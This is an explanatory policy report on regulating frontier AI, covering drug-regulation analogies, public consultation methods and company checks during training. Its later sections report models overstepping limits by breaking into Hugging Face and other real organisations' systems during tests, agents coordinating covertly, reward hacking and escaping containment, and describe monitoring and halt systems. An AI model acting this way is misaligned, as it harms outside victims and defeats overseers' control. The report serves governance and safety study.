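The FDA controls drugs mainly by approving their sale, but it also has to agree before anyone tests a drug on people. The comparable moment for an AI model is the first time it runs with access to real machines, which may be during an internal test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during such tests. Salvador's proposed requirement for authorization before training could prevent such harm if the regulator also checked that the tests were properly isolated. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is weaker here because it would only require developers to notify the regulator of large training runs and share information about them.

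Open weights cannot be recalled after release as a drug can. In 1937 inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, but no regulator can collect every copy of a downloaded file. Revoking a deployment card would stop the developer but not the people who already have copies. Salvador would therefore test a model with the techniques its future users will have, which for open weights includes retraining it to remove its safeguards.

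### A regulator that knows less than the company

The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, pilots and other specialists. An AI regulator would struggle to hire comparable experts, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, according to figures Salvador cites.

Requiring approval can produce missing knowledge, so a lack of knowledge is not a decisive argument against it. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute on its report, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. The burden of proof was on the companies, and the agency learned from each application.

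A regulator that learns from companies can also come to depend on them. About a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Companies' fees pay for around half of the agency's budget, and the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account to those companies for its spending. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommends mandatory fees for AI, to give the regulator enough money. Companies would have less leverage if Congress set the fees and companies had no part in reviewing the budget.

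The FDA judged only safety for 24 years before it had to judge effectiveness. An AI regulator could also start with the few requirements it can check. Salvador suggests that a first version might cover only release, and that authorization before training could be added once models become more attractive to thieves. The incidents of 2026 favor starting with the stages before release, because models have already done damage there. Inspectors can also check the locks on a data center or the isolation of a test more reliably than anyone can yet measure what a model can do.

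## When and how to consult the public

Salvador's approval process lets the public comment on draft requirements but gives it no part in decisions about particular models. Other fields have consulted people earlier, sometimes giving them the power to stop the work. How much a consultation achieves depends on when people are consulted, what they are asked, and whether the decision-maker has promised to act on the answer.

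### What the public can decide at each stage

Before anyone trains a model, the public can help decide its purpose and how much risk is acceptable. For example, a panel could consider whether a country wants models that find unknown flaws in software, since this ability helps both defenders and attackers. This is difficult because participants have to discuss a model that does not exist yet.

Before a supervised trial or a limited release, the public can help decide where it takes place, who monitors it, what would end it, and who pays for damage. This is separate from getting participants' consent, because a trial of driverless cars, for example, also affects pedestrians who never signed up.

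Before general release, the public can help write the rules for the model's behavior, including whether it should share political opinions. By then the company has paid for training and has a strong reason to resist advice not to release the model.

After release, people can report harm that no test predicted. A complaint is useful only if someone has to answer it and can order a correction. Lawsuits and school bans also put pressure on companies.

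Some tasks do not suit a public panel at any stage. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, gives the example of diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. A panel could instead set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance, and later review whether officials kept to them. For example, it might allow officials to cut off access to a model for a week without a hearing. Specialists would judge whether a particular incident justified doing so.

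### Five methods

The sizes and times in this table are typical, but individual exercises vary widely.

| Method | How it works | Size and time | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | An authority publishes a proposal and anyone may reply | Dozens to millions of replies; one to three months | Organized groups dominate; fake replies are cheap |
| Survey | A sample of people answers fixed questions | About 1,000 people; minutes each | People answer without information or discussion |
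| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and write recommendations | 40 to 150 people; several days, often spread over months | Slow and expensive; small groups may be absent |
| Deliberative poll | A sample answers a survey, reads a briefing, discusses it, questions experts and answers again | 200 to several thousand people; often a weekend | The organizers write the questions |
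| Online voting on statements | People vote on short statements and add their own | Hundreds or thousands of people; minutes each, over days or weeks | Little discussion; moderators choose which statements stay |

Fake comments can overwhelm a written consultation. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. Surveys avoid this problem, but Frazier points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that they give only a broad indication of what people think of a proposal.

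A survey can measure opinion more precisely than an assembly because it can include more people. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 people and about 15 for a sample of 40. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random draw of 40 people would also miss it about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for a draw of 150. Organizers can reserve places for such groups, or combine a survey with an assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and an assembly of 40, which produced 20 proposals.

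A deliberative poll can show whether discussion changes people's minds. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups. If opinions change only among the people who deliberated, the cause is probably the deliberation and not the news.

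### Cambridge's rules for genetic research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They feared that it might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes, so leading researchers called for a voluntary pause. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and proposed safety rules. In June 1976 these became the basis of federal guidelines for publicly funded research.

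On the evening the guidelines came out, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing about experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city then appointed eight residents from outside the field to a review board. They included a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer.

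The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, according to "Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make" in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans, and the board hosted debates over competing safety rules. If the board failed to agree on rules that the city council would accept, the city might ban the research completely.

The board allowed the research under stricter rules than the federal ones, including a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so the rules evidently did not drive researchers away, though one city is not enough evidence that they attracted anyone.

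The board's advice mattered because the laboratories were in Cambridge and the city could forbid their work. A city would have much less power over a frontier model, because the developer could train it elsewhere and the model could still harm the city's residents. A national legislature could more credibly threaten to forbid the work.

### Consultation before field tests

In 2011, the British SPICE project planned a field test of equipment that might one day help cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere through a hose held up by a balloon. The test would have pumped only water, to a height of one kilometer. It posed little physical danger, but it was a step towards a technology that could affect the climate of every country.

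The research councils funding SPICE created a stage gate, a checkpoint where an independent panel would review the project before the test could go ahead. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, list its five conditions. The team had to:

1. identify the risks, and show that it could manage them and that they were acceptable;
2. comply with the relevant regulations;
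3. explain the project's nature and purpose clearly;
4. describe possible uses and effects, with a plan for reviewing them;
5. have ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel found that the team had met the first two conditions but had more work to do on the other three, and the councils postponed the test. Cardiff University researchers held workshops in which almost all participants were willing to let the test proceed, but very few were comfortable with using the technology itself. The project's leader canceled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and concerns about conflicts of interest raised by a patent application from people involved in the project.

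A review of physical safety alone would have let the test go ahead. The workshops also show why organizers should ask separately about a trial and about the technology it may lead to. Someone who supports a trial of a model in 200 hospitals may still oppose its general release.

EU Directive 2001/18/EC requires governments to consult the public before a field trial of a genetically modified organism and to allow a reasonable time for replies. The developer needs written consent from a national authority, which normally has 90 days to decide and may take up to 30 more for the consultation. The developer cannot keep secret the trial's location, its purpose or the environmental risk assessment. The authority can still approve a trial that most respondents oppose.

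A similar rule could apply before the limited release of a frontier model. The list of facts that must be made public would be especially useful because AI companies keep much of their safety evidence confidential. The fixed deadline would keep a consultation from delaying the decision indefinitely.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles for judging their answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to write a constitution based on public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

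A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools could not track. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

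To choose among these, software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cutoff was about 0.72. If 95% of group A and 80% of group B agreed with a statement, it would score 0.76 and pass. With only 40% agreement in group B, it would score 0.38 and fail, even if group A was large enough that most participants agreed with it.

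*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly avoids this, since either group can block a statement. But it does not protect minorities too small or scattered to form a voting group, such as people with a rare disability.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and math, and the one with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. It also explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether the landing was fake, while the other model refused to answer. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution.

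The researchers made several important choices themselves. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Anthropic kept the final decision and did not adopt the whole public constitution. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, criticizes the company for not going further. According to her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026 with input from outside experts and Claude, but not from the public. Anthropic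 could have asked many more people, since in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week about how they use AI and what they hope it will do.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey on model behavior

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to 10 outside teams, selected from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. One project, vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, dealt with who should make decisions about AI and under what oversight. The teams recruited their own participants, and OpenAI did not have to follow the results. OpenAI later formed a small team to continue the work. Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported.

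OpenAI consulted people directly about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. For each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.

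An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that the public supports the Model Spec, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences and might have agreed with people even where the Spec was unclear. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

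OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI had a reason to overrule participants on tailored political content, because such content could enable large-scale manipulation. Someone ranking individual answers would have had little reason to consider that danger. OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again, but it did not check its final proposals with them. Its own staff made the decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may propose a change and that people from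 several parts of the company approve the final text.

### Meta's community forums

Meta has run larger discussions with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the first, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, were about generative AI, and each included more than 1,000 people from several countries. The discussions were deliberative polls, which use samples meant to reflect each country's population.

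Participants in Meta's forums gave their opinions on possible rules, but Meta decided what to do with the results. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* reports that participants in the second AI forum discussed how AI agents should offer personalized help and interact with users. Landemore considers the forums proof that large-scale deliberation works, but she describes the ones on AI as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she names no product decision that followed. Stanford has since organized an industry-wide forum on AI agents.

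### Proposals for a larger public role

None of these company exercises asked whether to build or release a model, and no known exercise in 2026 did either. That year produced mainly proposals. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for making community and global assemblies part of international AI governance. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) presents recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments.

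Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three AI constitutions from a pool that includes proposals from AI companies, but would not write any. The briefing would help them judge the options, but whoever put together the pool could leave out ones the companies disliked.

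*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026) comes closest to addressing the decision about what to build. It proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, on how fast frontier AI should advance. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would benefit from slowing down together, but each fears that the others would keep racing. A joint slowdown would require independent verification and a witness that all sides trust, because evaluators who work for the companies and use the companies' own risk limits would not reassure a rival government.

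An assembly could make a slowdown more legitimate, but it could not detect a secret training run. Detecting one would still require inspectors and governments willing to admit them.

Landemore has also suggested a faster first step, in which chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. Slower discussions and citizens' assemblies could then correct it. But Landemore acknowledges that AI models can distort people's views when summarizing them. *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often gave answers reflecting more extreme values than the average respondent's, and tended to understate the differences between people. The companies would also control the models, so independent researchers would need to compare the summary with the original answers.

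### Whether companies consult late and on minor matters

The company exercises support the criticism that consultation comes late. OpenAI and Meta asked about the behavior of products they already intended to offer. Anthropic ran its experiment earlier in a model's development, but still assumed it would build the model.

Public consultation also has a weak position inside companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine people involved in public participation at AI companies and three outside experts. They described occasional projects with little money, management support or contact with product teams. Commercial secrecy limited what staff could share. Twelve interviews from 2023 are too few and too old to show how often consultation fails now, though they can explain why it fails.

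DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that when companies consult the public, they choose the agenda and can ignore the answers. It also criticizes narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. Excluding them may improve the data, as Anthropic's researchers found, but it leaves out people whom AI will also affect. Teaching them about AI first would be fairer, though more expensive.

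*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that better consultation is not enough. A vote can overlook harm that falls on a minority, and a discussion that seeks consensus can hide disagreement. A company can also leave out any question that threatens its business. People therefore need ways to challenge the company's decisions, even if it did not consult them.

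According to Cohen and Suzor, this requires the ability to organize, a separation of powers, and independent information. If a model gave worse medical advice to people with a rare disease, a patients' group would need the money and staff to bring a complaint, a body outside the company's control to hear it, and test results that the company had not selected. Without these, the group would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

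A right to challenge decisions has drawbacks. A company could use it to delay a competitor, and well-funded groups could use it more than poor ones. Time limits and public funding for affected groups would reduce both problems. The right is still worth having, because no panel of 100 people can represent everyone a general-purpose model may affect.

### Whether lay people can judge technical risk

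Critics also argue that most people know too little about AI to judge its risks. Supporters reply that how much risk to accept is a question of values. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes such questions as political dilemmas that company owners, experts and politicians cannot settle alone.

Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model would speed up medical research but create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that shuts down hospitals. People who depend on hospitals have as much right as the people who build models to judge whether this trade is acceptable, because knowing how to train a model does not settle that question.

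Facts and values are harder to separate when experts disagree. If some put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 10, a panel has to decide whom to believe or how cautious to be. Its decision will depend heavily on who writes the briefing. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would mean little to a panel unless the briefing explained why they differ so much.

The Cambridge board is good evidence that non-specialists can handle technical subjects. Its members learned enough in a few months to write workable safety rules. But they started with detailed guidelines from scientists and heard from both sides, so their success does not show that a panel could write a test for dangerous AI abilities from scratch. Experts should estimate the risk and explain their uncertainty, while the panel helps decide how much risk is acceptable and under what conditions.

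Speed is a harder problem for frontier AI. The 150-member French Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months, which is too long to repeat for every release. A standing panel could set rules for a whole class of models in advance and meet again only when a model raises a new question. Members who already knew the basics might need only a few weeks to consider a particular release. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 could have been long enough for this.

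### A procedure that can change the outcome

A company or regulator could use the following procedure:

1. Name the decision and the person or body that will make it. Start before the company has announced a date or signed contracts that depend on approval.
2. State which answers are possible, including a refusal. The decision-maker should promise to follow the recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it by a fixed date.
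3. Have an independent organization choose participants by lot and pay them for their time. Reserve places for people who face particular risks, including those who do not use the product.
4. Give participants evidence from the developer, independent testers and critics. Let them call their own witnesses and add questions to the agenda.
5. Ask about purposes, acceptable risk and conditions, and publish minority views alongside the recommendation.
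6. Show participants the proposed decision, so that they can correct misunderstandings. Do not take the next step until the final reply is public.
7. Let people outside the panel challenge the decision before an independent body, and reopen it if the model or the evidence changes substantially.

When a decision could seriously harm people outside the company, a government should run the public consultation or appoint the organization that does, because a company can drop a voluntary consultation at any time.

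Large numbers of participants do not guarantee influence. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam make this point about online platforms in Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Several signs suggest that a consultation cannot change the outcome:

- The company has already announced the launch date.
- Participants can comment on the model's tone or features but cannot recommend against release.
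- The company selects the participants, writes the questions and summarizes the answers, with no outside check.
- Only customers take part, although the product also affects other people.
- Nobody has to reply to the recommendations.
- The company publishes the number of participants but does not say which decisions they changed.

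## Checks during training and use inside the company

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model does during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. The model most responsible for the worst case was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no release rule would have applied to it.

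The version used inside the company also often has fewer safeguards than the one customers get, since developers run some tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI protected outsiders better from customers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol than from its own tests.

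### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, which was about the same size, could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to solve the test.

The models ran as agents, copies that work on a task by themselves. Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident and found that around 1,200 agents had cooperated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 700 took part in the attack, an attempt to get the answers to the test from Hugging Face.

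The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and into an account at another service.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI began treating the activity as a security incident on July 5, after an internal service broke down. On July 19, agents exploited another flaw and eventually gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

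A fixed rule that automatically stopped a test after any unauthorized internet access, until someone explained the access, might have helped. It would have stopped this test in May. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the June alert reached people who could have stopped the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Training may have encouraged this. In one training run, agents learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and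 got full credit.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

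- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organization's system in January 2026.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
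- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

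Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had read the records, and even the July search missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million. Companies therefore have to use AI to check AI at this scale, and people can examine only a small sample of its judgments.

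Anthropic's explanation changed in the same direction as OpenAI's. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in a way that let them carry on and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The newest model was the only one to stop, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

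An experiment by the company gives better evidence that such behavior can begin in training. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, that allowed cheating. In later simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

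Anthropic had already corrected some training for this reason. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier version. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During that month it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. It had to fix and re-review each flagged environment before using it again. This was a full checkpoint, but it sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, as OpenAI's on-call staff had done.

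### What OpenAI paused, and why

After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that the next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even for a model it does not plan to release.

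OpenAI kept the largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and restarted it on August 28. By then the company had isolated its research systems more strongly and extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new rules for the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

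Less than a month later, the new arrangements failed. On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, well over the 30 minutes in its own rules. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

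OpenAI says the resulting pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. At first, the company seems to have stopped only the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes it as saying that it "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that this decision came hours after a disclosure on September 25 that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.

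The stated purpose was to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The condition was sensible, but OpenAI both set it and decided when it had been met.

### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. It now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

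The September incident involved all three. The network restriction, a technical safeguard, had a gap. Stopping the run was an operational task, and it took too long. OpenAI then learned from the investigation which of its assumptions had been wrong.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case for that run. By its own account, the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although monitoring did work, detecting an escape is of little use if nobody can end it quickly. A better safety case would have included a maximum time for stopping the run and the results of recent drills.

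Such documents are worth demanding even when they are imperfect, because a reviewer can take each assumption in them and ask how the company tested it, how recently, and what would happen if it were wrong. A general assurance that a training run is safe doesn't give the reviewer any specific assumptions to test.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Safety cases are also hard to apply to training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that they are normally about deploying a system in a given context. An aircraft design stays much the same after its tests, but a model in training keeps changing, so evidence about last week's version may no longer hold. A safety case for training therefore has to rely mainly on containment, and someone has to update it as the model improves.

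### OpenAI's three stages

In November OpenAI published the scheme it now uses from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks | What can stop the model |
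|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without internet access | Whether its strongest models can break out of the isolation | An automatic stop if monitoring detects internet access; a central halt order |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Before the move: whether the model obeys restrictions, how it behaves in replays of past programming work, and how easily people can monitor it | Filters against misuse, an automatic review of risky actions, and monitoring |
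| External deployment | Customers' data and tools | Before the move: more safety tests, simulated attacks, and alerts from internal use; outside tests for the most capable models | Filters, monitoring and action against users |

The central halt system, called the Control Room, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if researchers forgot to build a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. Similarly, a medicine stays off the market if the drug regulator misses its deadline.

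OpenAI gives several reasons for strict control at the research stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Experiments can be larger than anything customers run. In one, the company set 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem. Training also involves vast numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

The move to internal deployment is the most important of the scheme's checkpoints. A model that had no internet access gains it, along with access to the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolating the model and more on the model behaving well, with monitoring in case it doesn't.

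Everyone with authority over this checkpoint works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the scheme, outsiders test the model during preparations for release, when staff have already been using it on real work. Outsiders might never test a model that stays inside the company. A stronger version would require an outside test before broad internal use and let the tester delay that use by objecting.

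### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Anthropic has no published equivalent of OpenAI's three stages, but it controls some of the same activities. It runs most training and testing in isolated environments and monitors most of its staff's use of agents. Much of this monitoring is "offline", meaning it examines records afterwards, so it can reveal a pattern of bad behavior but cannot prevent the first instance. For the agents that work most independently, Anthropic also uses isolation or a filter that checks actions as they happen. Software reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect.

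The incidents occurred in a gap in these rules. Anthropic admits that its security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It now asks every organization that tests its less guarded models to check that the model is isolated before each evaluation and to monitor it as it works. It also advises testers to tell the model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because a model can discover that it does have access.

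*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, shows who had authority at the time. Anthropic's policy called for a written case that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an "alert threshold" triggered a response plan, which internal councils had to review and approve.

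Google DeepMind's rule started a review in response to a test result, while OpenAI's scheme starts one when the model's access changes. OpenAI's trigger is safer for internal use, because a test can underestimate a model, but staff will know when they are about to connect it to the company's source code. Ideally a company would use both triggers. All three companies make the final decision themselves.

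Anthropic also weakened one part of its policy. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Who else could have a say

The mildest legal rule would require a company to notify a regulator before it trains or internally uses a model above some threshold. A rule triggered by planned release would have missed OpenAI's research model, but one triggered by computing power or by access to real machines could have covered it. The regulator would gain only the right to be informed, but it would know which companies to question about isolation and whom to call when a hospital reports a strange intrusion.

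Some state disclosure laws already create duties for internal use, but companies still have much freedom over when they assess risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that risk assessment "may take place" at any point in a model's life, including during development. A regulator that wants an assessment before internal use would have to specify that timing.

Requiring authorization before training, as Salvador proposes, would give the regulator much more power. Approving every run would be slow, since companies start many runs and change them often. The regulator could instead approve the facility based on its network isolation, its monitoring and the speed of its halt system. The company could then start new runs under the same approval. After a serious escape, it would lose that approval until inspectors had seen the repairs. The regulator would need to repeat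 its tests without warning, because the September gap appeared just after OpenAI had rebuilt its defenses.

Outside review can work without a new law, and both companies have invited some. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, and in November it announced a trial with embedded assessors from four organizations. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in internal monitoring. But a company that invites reviewers can limit what they see or stop inviting them. Jackson and Ford considered the limits of the Hugging Face investigation more frightening than the incident itself.

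Employees are often the first to know about a problem. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This helps when managers are willing to listen, but employees they ignore need a legal right to tell a regulator, with protection against dismissal. This right is most useful against concealment, as when a Volkswagen employee revealed the company's devices for cheating emissions tests. It helps less with honest mistakes. For example, the staff who let the June test continue apparently thought it was safe, so they had nothing to report.

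The people whose systems a model might attack have no say in advance because nobody knows who they will be, so a regulator has to represent them before any harm occurs. After an attack, they need to be told quickly. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24 and began notifying the organizations involved on July 27. A law could set a deadline for such notices so that victims would not depend on the company's goodwill. State prosecutors can also demand answers after an incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

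### Pausing alone or together

The usual objection to a pause is that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. Anthropic used this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. If the careful company falls behind, others may build the same dangerous models with fewer precautions, and it will have less influence on how the industry behaves.

The events of 2026 support this objection only in part. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, but by September 1 it was preparing to release Astra. OpenAI acknowledged delays and great expense, but a pause of a few weeks to repair a known fault doesn't stop a leading company from competing. It may even save time if it prevents a worse accident. The objection is much stronger against a pause with no clear end, such as waiting until researchers can prove that a model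 is safe.

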